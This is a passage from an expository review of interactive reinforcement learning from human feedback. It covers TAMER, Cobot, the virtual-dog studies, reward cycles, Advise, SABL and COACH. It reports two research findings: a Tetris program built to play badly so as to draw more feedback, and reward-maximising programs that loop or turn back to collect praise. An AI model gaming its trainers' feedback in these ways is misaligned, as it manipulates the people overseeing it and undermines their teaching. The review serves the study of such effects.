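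One version of TAMER was adapted for Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels that can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stay still. While Nexi carries out one action, it says the name of the next one aloud. The trainer has two buttons for praising or punishing the current action and two more for the announced action. When the trainer presses a button for the announced action, the program predicts the state in which that action will take place and stores the state, the action and the reward as a training example. It learns from these examples together with the ordinary ones.

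In principle, Nexi could learn to avoid a crash without ever crashing. The virtual dog could learn the same way if it announced "left" next to a green cell and was scolded before it moved. In Sophie's Kitchen, the player gives guidance by picking out an object for the robot to use, whereas Nexi's trainer judges a plan the robot has already made.

The 2012 system was a prototype, and its designers had not yet compared training with and without the extra two buttons. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a later case study of Nexi by Knox, Stone and Breazeal, still described feedback on intended actions as preliminary work. The prototype shows that a program can accept such feedback, but it does not show whether people would use four buttons reliably. Its designers hoped eventually to replace the extra buttons by using the trainer's tone of voice to tell whether a comment was about the past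 or the future.

Another option is to train the people who give feedback. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices computer-generated guidance on how to demonstrate a movement to a robot. The robot's learning improved by 89% on the skill the novices practised and by 70% on skills they hadn't practised. The novices gave demonstrations rather than rewards, so the result may not apply to the timing of rewards. In Sophie's Kitchen, simply telling people that their messages were feedback didn't stop them from giving guidance.

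### When feedback arrives late

Ordinary feedback has the opposite timing problem, because a fast learner has already moved on when it arrives.

Knox and Stone faced this problem in Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one of them. The program chose an action about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that each signal was about a single action, and that the trainer took between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds to respond, with every delay in that range equally likely.

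Suppose the trainer presses the praise button just as action D ends, after actions A, B and C. For each action, the program works out how much of the time it was on screen falls between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before the press. Dividing by 0.4, the length of that range, gives the probability that the press was about that action:

| Action | Seconds before the press | Overlap with the range | Share of the signal |
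|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| B | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

A press worth +1 gives 0.375 each to A and B, 0.25 to C and nothing to D. If the trainer presses again 0.15 seconds later, every action is one row further back, so B and C get 0.375 each, D gets 0.25 and A gets nothing. The version of TAMER in the Nexi case study adds up the shares each action receives, which gives A 0.375, B 0.75, C 0.625 and D 0.25.

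If the trainer meant B, the program correctly gives B the most credit, but it also gives C nearly as much, which C doesn't deserve. More training usually reduces this problem, because B will come before other actions too and the trainer can judge C separately. But if C always follows B, the program can't learn from repeated praise which of them the trainer liked. Always shifting the signal back to B is simpler but does no better here. With the same range of delays, it would pick the right action only 37.5% of the time.

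None of this is necessary if the learner acts slowly enough for people to respond to each move before the next, as in Tetris, where Knox and Stone's program made less than one decision per second. For faster tasks, the designer has to guess how long people take to respond. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), many researchers treat all delays within a typical range of reaction times as equally likely, but the best choice "remains unclear and largely unexplored".

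A physical robot adds a delay of its own. When Nexi switched from one action to another, its program recorded the new action immediately, but its body took a moment to change its movement. A trainer could praise the end of a turn after the program had already recorded a move forwards. Knox and colleagues dealt with this by making each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. Even then, with delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the reward from a press half a second after a switch is split equally between the old action and the new one. Knox successfully trained five behaviours, but he was the only trainer and knew the system well.

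Spreading a signal over past actions can't help if the signal is guidance, and timing alone doesn't show which signals are guidance. A press 0.1 seconds after an action begins is too early to be a reaction to it, but it could be late praise for the previous action or early encouragement for the new one.

### What delay and silence cost

The simulations in *DQN-TAMER* give some idea of the damage. A program has to find its way through an 8 × 8 maze, starting five steps from the goal. A simulated trainer sends +1 when the program gets closer to the goal and −1 when it doesn't. In the runs with delay, 30% of the signals arrive immediately, 60% arrive one step late and 10% arrive two steps late. The maze also gives its own reward for reaching the goal. The experiment compares four learners:

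| Learner | Uses the maze's reward? | Uses the trainer's signals? |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | Yes | No |
| DQN with added feedback | Yes | Yes, as extra reward for the latest step |
| Deep TAMER | No | Yes, spread over recent steps |
| DQN-TAMER | Yes | Yes, spread over recent steps, with less and less weight |

Adding the trainer's signals to the reward made DQN learn faster, but when the signals were delayed, it did only about as well as it would have with no trainer.

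In this example, a good step earns +1 and a bad step −1, and the signal arrives immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. If each step is as likely to be good as bad, the late signals cancel out on average, and a good step receives an average of 0.3 instead of 1. If the program instead keeps stepping away from the goal and back again, each good step gets its own signal 30% of the time, the −1 for the previous bad step 60% of the time, and the +1 for the good step before that 10% of the time. The average is 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2, so the program learns to avoid good steps. The TAMER-based learners in this experiment assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. Spreading each signal equally over three steps would raise the average in this example to about −0.07, which still has the wrong sign.

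Missing signals also slowed learning, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was infrequent. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze's own reward. The same happened in a harder task, where a taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to a destination. A learner like the virtual dog can't fall back on another reward in this way, because it learns only from the trainer's signals.

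Plain errors seem easier to tolerate. In a demonstration, a small robot car learned to get through a maze by watching a real person's face. The program that recognised facial expressions mistook good for bad or bad for good about 15% of the time. If such mistakes are random, a good step that should earn +1 still gets an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, which is weaker but has the right sign.

The simulated trainers are easier to learn from than Sophie's players in one important way, because they never ask for an action in advance. They also stay silent at random, whereas some people in Hilpert and colleagues' study would have stayed silent on purpose, to let a robot explore or because it was already doing well.

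## Does the same action get the same feedback as the learner improves?

In May 2000, researchers at AT&T Labs began letting users of an online community train a chat program called Cobot with rewards and punishments. After five months, Cobot had learned what its most active trainers liked, but its average reward had fallen. If people reward actions by a fixed rule, a program that does more of what they reward should collect more reward, so the way users gave feedback had probably changed.

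### Cobot's falling rewards

The community was LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990. Its users move between rooms, chat, and type verbs such as "hug" to perform simulated actions. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, bring up a topic in one of four ways, comment on the mood in the room, introduce two users to each other, or start one of two kinds of "roll call". In a roll call, someone announces something, such as that they are tired of a celebrity, and everyone who agrees joins in.

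Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot also counted hugs and spanks as weaker signals. It estimated each user's preferences separately and combined the estimates for the users present.

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues recorded 63,123 actions and 3,171 reward or punishment events from 254 users, about one event for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 events or fewer, while "User M" gave 594 and "User S" gave 69.

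Cobot clearly learned from Users M and S. M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time, compared with 22% for a program choosing at random. The policy for S chose social comments 38% of the time, compared with 11% at random. When M was in the Living Room, Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards what M liked. But both users gave feedback less and less often.

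Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling average. Users may have grown bored, since LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and a feature that was exciting at first could become irritating. Satisfied users may also have stopped commenting because, once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake.

Suppose a user likes roll calls and at first rewards half of them. Cobot starts out choosing them 22% of the time, so its average reward is 0.11 per action. Later it chooses them 99% of the time, but the user now rewards only one in twenty, so the average drops to about 0.05 even though Cobot does what the user wants more than four times as often.

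A user who had grown tired of roll calls and mostly ignored them would produce the same numbers. It helps a little that the total number of rewards and punishments also fell, since this means users weren't simply replacing rewards with punishments, but bored users can also give less feedback.

There is also some evidence of boredom. Cobot's policy for a third trainer, User O, suggests that O especially disliked roll calls when there had been several already or Cobot kept repeating the same one. Cobot could learn this preference because its state included some information about recent roll calls, but it had no way to represent a loss of interest over several months. Before the reward experiment, novelty also had a large effect on how much people interacted with Cobot. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) report in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that when Cobot began answering questions about who socialised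 with whom, interactions with it rose from three in every 1,000 events in the room to more than 50.

Other causes could have lowered the average too. User M may have visited the Living Room less often. Many users tried the new commands only a few times, and if most of them did so early, the average would fall even if nobody's standards changed. Some users also rewarded Cobot for answering a question. Answering wasn't one of the nine actions, and the program credited the reward to whichever of the nine it had chosen last.

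Isbell and colleagues could have tested whether M stopped giving feedback out of boredom or satisfaction by making Cobot suddenly stop doing roll calls. If M had been satisfied, M would probably have started giving feedback again, whereas a bored M might have been relieved. But Cobot was in a live community whose members came and went, and the researchers considered it virtually impossible to repeat an experiment there under the same conditions.

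### The same step from three different dogs

MacGlashan and colleagues had much more control over their learner, a virtual dog, because they fixed its route in advance. The dog appeared to learn, but the trainer's slider did not affect its route.

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant trained a dog for three episodes, which all began in the same cell and ended at the yellow goal. In the first two episodes, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest clean route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the ratings of its first step, on the scale from −50 to 50:

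| First two episodes | Third episode | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

All three groups rated the same action in the same state, so their ratings should have been similar if feedback didn't depend on the learner's policy. Instead, people whose dog had been bad tended to praise the action, and the others tended to scold it. The first group's mean rating was 28 points above the second's and about 21 above the third's, and each difference was roughly one standard deviation.

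The researchers first used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether each group's ratings were reliably above or below zero. All three results were significant, but the result for the bad dogs was only narrowly so. Its p-value was about 0.04 in a one-sided test for praise and would have been about 0.09 in a two-sided test. A Kruskal–Wallis test then showed that ratings differed among the groups (p < 0.01). In pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the group with bad dogs differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01), but those two didn't differ significantly from each other. The evidence that people praised an improving dog is therefore weaker than the evidence that they rated it higher than the others, but the second finding is enough to show that the dog's earlier behaviour affected the ratings.

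Fatigue can't easily explain this difference. Everyone rated the step at the start of the third episode, so the groups should have been about equally tired. The detour has more steps than the other routes, so the group with alright dogs had given a few more ratings by then, but a few extra ratings are unlikely to turn praise into scolding. The slider also returned to the middle, labelled "Do Nothing", before every rating. Tired trainers who left it there would have recorded zeros, which would bring the groups closer together.

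It is less clear which information about the dog made the difference. Before training began, the researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of each kind of behaviour. The ratings may therefore reflect the label as well as the two episodes that participants watched. A trainer at home has to judge the dog only from what it does, so the effect might be weaker there. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants a label that didn't match their dog. The examples do rule out the possibility that trainers with bad dogs praised the detour just because they thought it was the best a dog could do, since those trainers had seen the shortest clean route.

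The results also don't quite fit the idea that people rate each action against the dog's usual behaviour. In the running example, the short clean route is worth 6, the detour 4 and the walk through the green cells 0. If the first step of the detour is also worth 4, it is 4 points better than usual for a bad dog, the same as usual for an alright dog, and 2 points worse for a good one. The alright dogs should then have got ratings near zero, but they got the lowest average of all. Perhaps their trainers expected the dog to have learned something from the first two episodes and were annoyed that it hadn't. Or perhaps people give credit for improvement and otherwise compare the dog with the best route, which would make the detour a mistake for both alright and good dogs.

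Professional animal trainers vary their feedback in this way on purpose. In the machine-learning conference version of their paper, MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysis, the field that studies such training, teaches people to praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and penalise it later. It also teaches them to praise good actions less as the animal adopts them. Cobot's satisfied users seem to have reduced their praise in the same way without any training. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, their learning algorithm, for feedback of this kind.

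For a program that pools old and new ratings, a change of sign is worse than a gradual decline in praise, because the early praise and later scolding cancel out. However, each participant in the experiment trained only one dog for three short episodes, and nobody watched a dog go all the way from bad to good. The experiment shows that people with different dogs rate the same step differently. It is only a reasonable guess that one person's ratings would change by a similar amount as their dog improved.

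### Making a Tetris player misbehave

The dog's trainers gave a rating after every step, so their ratings can't show whether people choose to give less feedback as a learner improves. Most other evidence suggests that people do give less over time. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues) summarises earlier research with TAMER as finding plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) also reports that people tend to give less feedback over time, and discusses this mainly in terms of fatigue. In Sophie's Kitchen, however, Thomaz and Breazeal found that rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training.

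In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues studied what makes people give feedback more or less often. In two experiments, students trained a TAMER program to play Tetris. They could press one key to praise the placement of the last piece and another to criticise it.

The first experiment tested whether people comment less because they know they are teaching. The researchers told 27 students that the program was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. In fact, the program learned from both groups. Some of the researchers expected the students who knew they were teaching to give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well, while the others would have no such reason to cut back.

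The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs played about equally well. The data on feedback frequency were 4.67 times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed, under a standard assumption about the size of any difference. This counts against the idea that people give less feedback mainly because they have decided the lesson is over. But both groups gave feedback very often throughout, perhaps because the instructions told them to press a key whenever the program made a good or bad move.

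In the second experiment, the researchers changed the instructions and asked students to press a key if they felt it was "necessary" to reward or punish the program. Students with an ordinary program gave less feedback than the teachers in the first experiment, although the situations were otherwise almost the same. This wasn't a randomised comparison, but it suggests that how often people give feedback depends partly on what they think silence means. People asked to step in when necessary may stay silent because the program is doing well, which they couldn't express by silence if they were asked to judge every move.

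The second experiment mainly tested whether a program could get more feedback by playing badly. It had 79 participants in three groups. In one group, the program always chose the move it predicted the trainer would like best. In another, it deliberately chose worse moves when the trainer's feedback became less frequent. It reacted quickly because its measure of frequency gave most weight to the latest moves. After a long run of feedback on every move, one move without feedback lowered the measure from 100% to 20%, and a second lowered it to 4%. In the third group, the program made just as many bad moves, but their timing depended on when a different trainer had stopped giving feedback.

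Across all participants, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The bad moves did make training less effective, since the programs that always chose their preferred move learned to play better than those in the other two groups.

The researchers then looked only at people who had trained their program to a decent standard, because a trainer won't notice built-in bad moves in a program that plays badly anyway. At the ninth test, 23 of the 79 programs cleared at most one row per game, while 47 cleared more than 100. Among the successful trainers, those whose program reacted to a lack of feedback gave the most feedback, but the difference from the ordinary group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

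This is weak evidence. The analysis kept 16 of the 19 people with ordinary programs but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because the researchers also removed anyone matched with an unsuccessful trainer. People who successfully trained a misbehaving program may have been unusually attentive from the start. Still, the result fits the idea that when a program plays well, its trainer has little to comment on until the program makes a mistake.

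### Why did feedback increase in Sophie's Kitchen?

Part of the conflict may come from how the studies measured feedback. Sophie's players trained the robot for as long as they thought necessary, so a satisfied player could end the session, and any silence after that wouldn't count. Cobot's users had no session to end, so their silence lowered the average for months.

In other studies, people who quit can make it look as though everyone is gradually giving less feedback. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) let 51 people train a Tetris program over the internet, as often as they liked for up to seven days. One group used the ordinary game, a second also saw a graph of how many rows the program had cleared, and a third saw a graph of how uncertain the program was about its moves. Feedback declined over time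 in all three groups. Everyone with the ordinary game had stopped training by about the 2,800th move, while some people in the other groups continued much longer. People leaving probably caused at least part of the decline, and the number who leave doesn't show whether those who stay are becoming less responsive.

Results from Li and colleagues show that people's willingness to keep giving feedback isn't fixed. Trainers who saw the performance graph gave 1.7 times more feedback than those with the ordinary game. Those who saw the uncertainty graph gave 3.9 times more, and their feedback fell off much more slowly. All the trainers did the same task with the same two keys, so neither the task nor the effort of pressing a key can explain the difference. Fatigue from a long task is therefore not the only influence on feedback, though it would explain why feedback fell over Cobot's five months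 and rose in a single session of Sophie's Kitchen.

The extra feedback wasn't necessarily useful. Programs trained with the uncertainty graph cleared an average of 645 rows per game, compared with 927 for those trained with the ordinary game and 1,242 for those trained with the performance graph, although these differences weren't statistically significant. The program's uncertainty went down whenever it got feedback in a similar situation, whether or not the feedback was right. People may have been trying to shrink the bars on the graph instead of teaching the program to play.

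Visible progress probably matters in Sophie's Kitchen too, where players said they gave more rewards once they realised that the rewards were working. But User M also had the chance to see that rewards worked, and still gave fewer of them. People may respond to progress by giving more feedback while there is more to teach, and less once there isn't. Sophie's players had a whole recipe to teach, and their pay depended on how much of it the robot could do alone. M seems to have wanted little from Cobot except roll calls. Tetris falls somewhere in between, because a program can always clear more rows.

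The effort of giving feedback is a less convincing explanation. Cobot's users had to type a command while chatting with other people, and Sophie's players had to drag the mouse to set the size of each reward, so both methods took some effort. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of advice that required the same physical effort. Twenty students helped a program with Mountain Car, the task of rocking a car up a hill. Ten pressed a key to approve or disapprove of the program's last action, and the other ten pressed a key to tell it whether to go left or right next.

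The students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those who gave approval, even though recommending an action ought to take more thought, because the adviser has to know what to do. They also responded to almost twice the share of their opportunities, though with so few people this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). The program always carried out a recommended action at once, whereas approval only changed a number inside it, and people may be more willing to keep helping when they can see the learner use their advice. Recommending may also have been easier than usual, because the researchers had explained the best solution to everyone before they started.

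Bignold and colleagues also found that people gave advice more readily in states that the car reached only after it had learned to drive well. They suggest that good behaviour is easier to judge and keeps people engaged. This is the opposite of what happened with Cobot, but each person took part in only one episode, and these states were usually the last they commented on before choosing to stop. Like Sophie's players, they could leave when they thought the car had learned, so the study couldn't record satisfied trainers staying silent for a long time.

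A scripted learner like the virtual dog could help separate these explanations. Trainers would work for a fixed time and give feedback only when they wanted to. Some dogs would be scripted to improve steadily and others to stay mediocre. If trainers get tired, feedback should fall by about the same amount for both kinds of dog. If they give less feedback because they are satisfied, it should fall mainly for the dogs that improve, and recover when one of those dogs walks through the green cells again.

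## Should feedback be read as a reward, a label or a comparison?

Suppose the virtual dog steps left and its trainer moves the slider to +30. A learning program can treat that number in at least three ways. As a reward, the number is like points in a game, and the program looks for behaviour that earns as many as possible in the long run. As a label, it means that stepping left was correct, so the dog should do the same whenever it is in that cell. As a comparison, it means that stepping left was better than what the dog usually does there, so the program should make the step more likely.

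If the task ends after the dog makes one move, all three readings favour the action that gets the most praise. They lead to different behaviour when the task takes several moves and the dog can return to a cell it has left.

### Praise as a reward to collect

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people give feedback that would work as a reward. In their Garden-Path task, a trainer teaches a virtual dog to follow a path into its house without entering the garden. The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four cells are garden. The trainer gives feedback with a slider that runs from −1 (a mild shock) through −0.5 (a scolding), 0 (nothing) and +0.5 (praise) to +1 (a few treats).

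In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 moves, which covered every possible move from every cell. Each move was made by a different dog. The researchers added up each person's ratings for six moves that form a loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. A dog that makes these moves follows the path almost to the house, turns into the garden, crosses it and comes out where it started. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with a mean of +1.20.

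Each rating makes sense by itself. The dog deserves praise for walking along the path towards the house or leaving the garden, and a scolding for entering the garden or staying in it. Suppose a trainer gives +0.5 for each good move, −0.5 for each bad one and +1 for entering the house. A lap of the loop has four good moves and two bad ones, so it earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1. Walking straight into the house earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 and ends the episode. A dog that does one lap first earns 3.5, and one that does ten laps first earns 12.5. With no time limit, a dog that wants as much reward as possible will never enter the house.

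Discounting later rewards solves this problem only if the dog discounts them heavily. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 17 and going straight in is worth about 2.5. With γ = 0.9, both are worth slightly more than 2, and going in is narrowly better. The trainer could also remove this loop by scolding twice as hard in the garden, which would bring the total for a lap down to 0, or by giving treats at the house and no praise along the way.

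Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. It can occur even when the feedback fully satisfies the assumptions of learning systems. In the first experiment, each person's ratings form a fixed table with one number for each move from each cell. A program could use this table as a Markovian and stationary reward function r(s, a). Solving the Bellman equation would then correctly give the policy with the highest return, and the dog would walk in circles. The table fails as a reward because the program adds up numbers that the trainer meant as separate comments.

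The trainers didn't think that dogs would dislike the loop. When asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 92% said that it would. The labels on the slider don't explain the result either. In a later version, 40 people used a scale of physical rewards and punishments, such as biscuits and shocks, and another 40 used a scale with only praise and scolding. The feedback contained at least one positive cycle for 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

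However, the people in the first experiment could not see one dog exploit their praise. In the second, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers had fixed its moves in advance. It improved during the first five days, walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh, and made the six-move loop on the eighth. Of the 37 people, 24 still gave the loop a positive total, with a mean of +0.67. Praise for correct steps declined from day 3 to day 8 but stayed positive. The decline may reflect a partial attempt to wean the dog off rewards, but it was too small to remove the positive cycle for most trainers.

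### Do people change their feedback when it fails?

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a longer run of good performance, in which 41 people watched a dog walk perfectly for seven days before it made the loop. The loop's mean total was +0.19, not significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55). Praise therefore seems to fade enough to weaken this cycle. But a dog that maximised reward might never reach seven perfect days, because it could start circling while people were still praising it generously.

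The next three experiments, with 180 people each, used programs that learned from the feedback. Four of the six programs maximised reward. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer wanted. One of these began with 2,592 possible policies, all equally likely, and favoured those that fitted the praise and scolding so far. Each person trained one program for ten days of at most ten steps each. In two experiments the learner looked like a dog, and in the third it was presented as a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

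People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the programs that read feedback as evidence. The reward-maximising programs often turned back before the goal to collect more praise. People did not respond in any of the experiments by giving these programs less praise overall for steps along the way. In the first experiment, they gave slightly more praise to programs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error, although the planners were better at exploiting it.

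In simulations, all the reward-maximising programs learned the task from a trainer that scolded the dog for going into the garden or walking backwards and gave it a large reward at the house. The human trainers therefore failed because their feedback did not match the way the programs used it. People might adapt with more practice, since ten short days may not be long enough to work out why a learner keeps turning back. But human feedback loses much of its convenience if users have to discover reward cycles and redesign their praise.

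Reading feedback as a reward also makes it hard to explain why a learner keeps up a taught behavior after training ends. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing this way. If he had done it only for the praise, he would have had no reason to continue once the praise stopped. Ho and colleagues argue that feedback works best as information about the value of an action.

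### Praise as a label

TAMER always takes the action with the highest estimated rating and never adds up future feedback, so it avoids reward cycles. In the cell next to the house, going in has an estimate of +1 and turning into the garden has −0.5, so the dog goes in, even though the garden leads back to a place where it could earn more praise. Choosing actions this way is the same as maximising reward with γ = 0.

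The trainer must therefore consider an action's later consequences when rating it. If the dog gets treats only for entering the house, TAMER learns only the last step, because its estimate for every earlier step is 0. A reward-maximising program can learn the whole route from the same treats. Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER's estimate as an approximation to Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy the trainer has in mind. On this interpretation, a rating of an early step already includes its consequences.

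People don't always give such labels. Ho and colleagues sorted the 39 trainers in their first experiment by their pattern of ratings. Seventeen mostly praised correct moves and scolded incorrect ones, but another 17 tended to praise the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. If such a trainer gives +0.5 for a step in either direction, the ratings give TAMER no basis for choosing the step that leads home. Most of these trainers had understood the goal, since all but five mentioned going to the house when asked to describe the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it which direction to go.

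TAMER still uses the size of each rating. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, go further and treat feedback only as "right" or "wrong". Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, then

P(the action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If 80% of labels are correct, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is correct, and three give about 0.98. If only 55% are correct, three give about 0.65. Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones have the same effect as three "right" labels alone. In the full version, Advise also assumes that each state has only one correct action, so praise for one action counts against the others.

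Advise is meant to work alongside a program that also learns from ordinary rewards. It takes the probability that each action is best according to the program's own experience, multiplies it by the probability according to the trainer's labels, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the program's experience gives left a 30% chance of being best and right a 70% chance, while the trainer's labels give left 80% and right 20%. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the program goes left 63% of the time. Since the labels never become part of the reward, the program can't earn more by repeating a loop of actions to collect them.

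Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three ways of converting feedback into numerical rewards or values, using small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In each game, they tested every method with four combinations of feedback frequency and accuracy. Advise had the highest average score in six of the eight tests, and its lead was large in both games when correct feedback followed every move. But the teacher was simulated and kept to one standard throughout, and Advise was given the true value of C. If a real trainer's standard rises, early "right" labels and later "wrong" ones cancel out in Δ, as they do in TAMER's pooled ratings.

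Researchers disagree about how to classify these methods. Zhang and colleagues put Advise under "human feedback as reward" and TAMER under "human feedback as value", whereas Griffith and colleagues, who introduced Advise, say explicitly that they don't treat feedback as a reward. How the program uses the signal matters more than the classification, and neither TAMER nor Advise is designed to maximize total feedback over a trajectory.

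### What does silence mean?

A label can also be missing. Recording a trainer's silence as 0 gives it a fixed meaning, which is wrong for many trainers. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues describe a model that lets a program infer what silence means from the trainer's habits. They and other researchers used this model to build a learning algorithm called SABL.

The trainer first judges whether an action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. If the trainer thinks it was right, they stay silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praise it. If they think it was wrong, they stay silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punish it. The chance of silence is therefore:

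- after a right action, (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻;
- after a wrong action, εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

If a trainer praises 90% of the actions they think are right, punishes 10% of those they think are wrong, and misjudges 5% of all actions, then μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. The trainer stays silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the program starts with even odds that an action was right, one silence lowers the probability to 14%, and a second silence after the same action lowers it to about 3%. If the praise and punishment rates were swapped, silence would be equally strong evidence that the action was right. If the two rates were equal, silence would not change the probability.

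To see which habits people have, Loftin and colleagues ran three studies with a simple game. An animal or object approached from one of the edges of the screen every two seconds, and a learner in the middle had to run towards it to chase it away. Trainers could reward the learner, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones:

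| Usually rewards right actions? | Usually punishes wrong actions? | Sessions in the first two studies | Sessions in the third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 93 | 446 |
| Yes | No | 125 | 59 |
| No | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| No | No | 3 | 10 |

In the first two studies, 105 people completed at least one session, and in more than half of all sessions silence was a sign of disapproval. But the researchers had recruited some people from dog-training groups, and in the first study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards alone. The third study had 211 participants from Mechanical Turk and offered a bonus if the learner performed well. The researchers counted only sessions in which the learner got at least half its moves right, and people both rewarded and punished in 86% of those. Whether the learner looked like a dog or a robot made no significant difference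 to the overall mix of strategies.

The program can learn each trainer's habits only if they stay the same. In the first study, trainers kept the same habits in about 85% of sessions. But of the 64 sessions that began with a trainer who mostly rewarded successes and left mistakes unpunished, 10 ended with the trainer punishing mistakes too, often after the learner had improved. These trainers were now less likely to stay silent after a mistake, so a program that still relied on their earlier habits would have misread their silence. Zhang and colleagues also note that instructions can change what silence means, for example when an experimenter tells trainers how the program will interpret it.

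The most serious problem for this model arises when a trainer goes quiet because they are satisfied, as some of Cobot's users may have done. Suppose the program assigns a 99% probability to an action being right and still assumes that the trainer praises right actions 90% of the time. Using the numbers above, three silences in a row lower that probability to about 30%, and the program may abandon the behaviour that satisfied the trainer.

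Trainers also make mistakes. Loftin and colleagues estimated that about 8.5% of explicit feedback in the first two studies was wrong, and 3.4% in one part of the third. Some trainers said they had pressed the wrong button or responded too late. SABL's error term can account for occasional mistakes like these, but not for a steady change in what silence means.

### Praise as a comparison

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a reading in which praise should fade as the learner improves. It uses the advantage, which they define as

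A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the dog takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows that policy from s onward, so it is the average of the Q-values in s, weighted by how often the dog chooses each action there.

Suppose the dog has three actions in a cell, worth 0, 5 and 10, and that its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. The value of the cell depends on its habits there, and so does the advantage of each action:

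| What the dog usually does | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer praises the middle action if the dog has always done the worst one, and scolds the dog for it if the dog has always done the best one. The trainer praises the best action less and less as the dog adopts it. Once the dog behaves perfectly, every advantage is zero or negative, and silence after a correct action means that nothing needs to change.

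In reinforcement learning, a program normally has to estimate advantages from rewards. MacGlashan and colleagues realised that a program could skip this step if the trainer's feedback already is an estimate of the advantage. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), changes the numbers θ that control the policy by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where f is the feedback, α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make action a more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the dog tries some actions less often than others, so a rare action gets a bigger change each time.

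Suppose the dog that chooses all three actions equally often tries the best one and gets +5. With α = 0.05 and a common type of policy called a softmax, this update raises the chance of choosing that action from 33% to about 39%. A rating of −5 would lower it, and silence, recorded as 0, would leave the policy unchanged. Under COACH, the dog therefore doesn't forget a behaviour just because a satisfied trainer has stopped praising it.

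### What the convergence proof asks of the trainer

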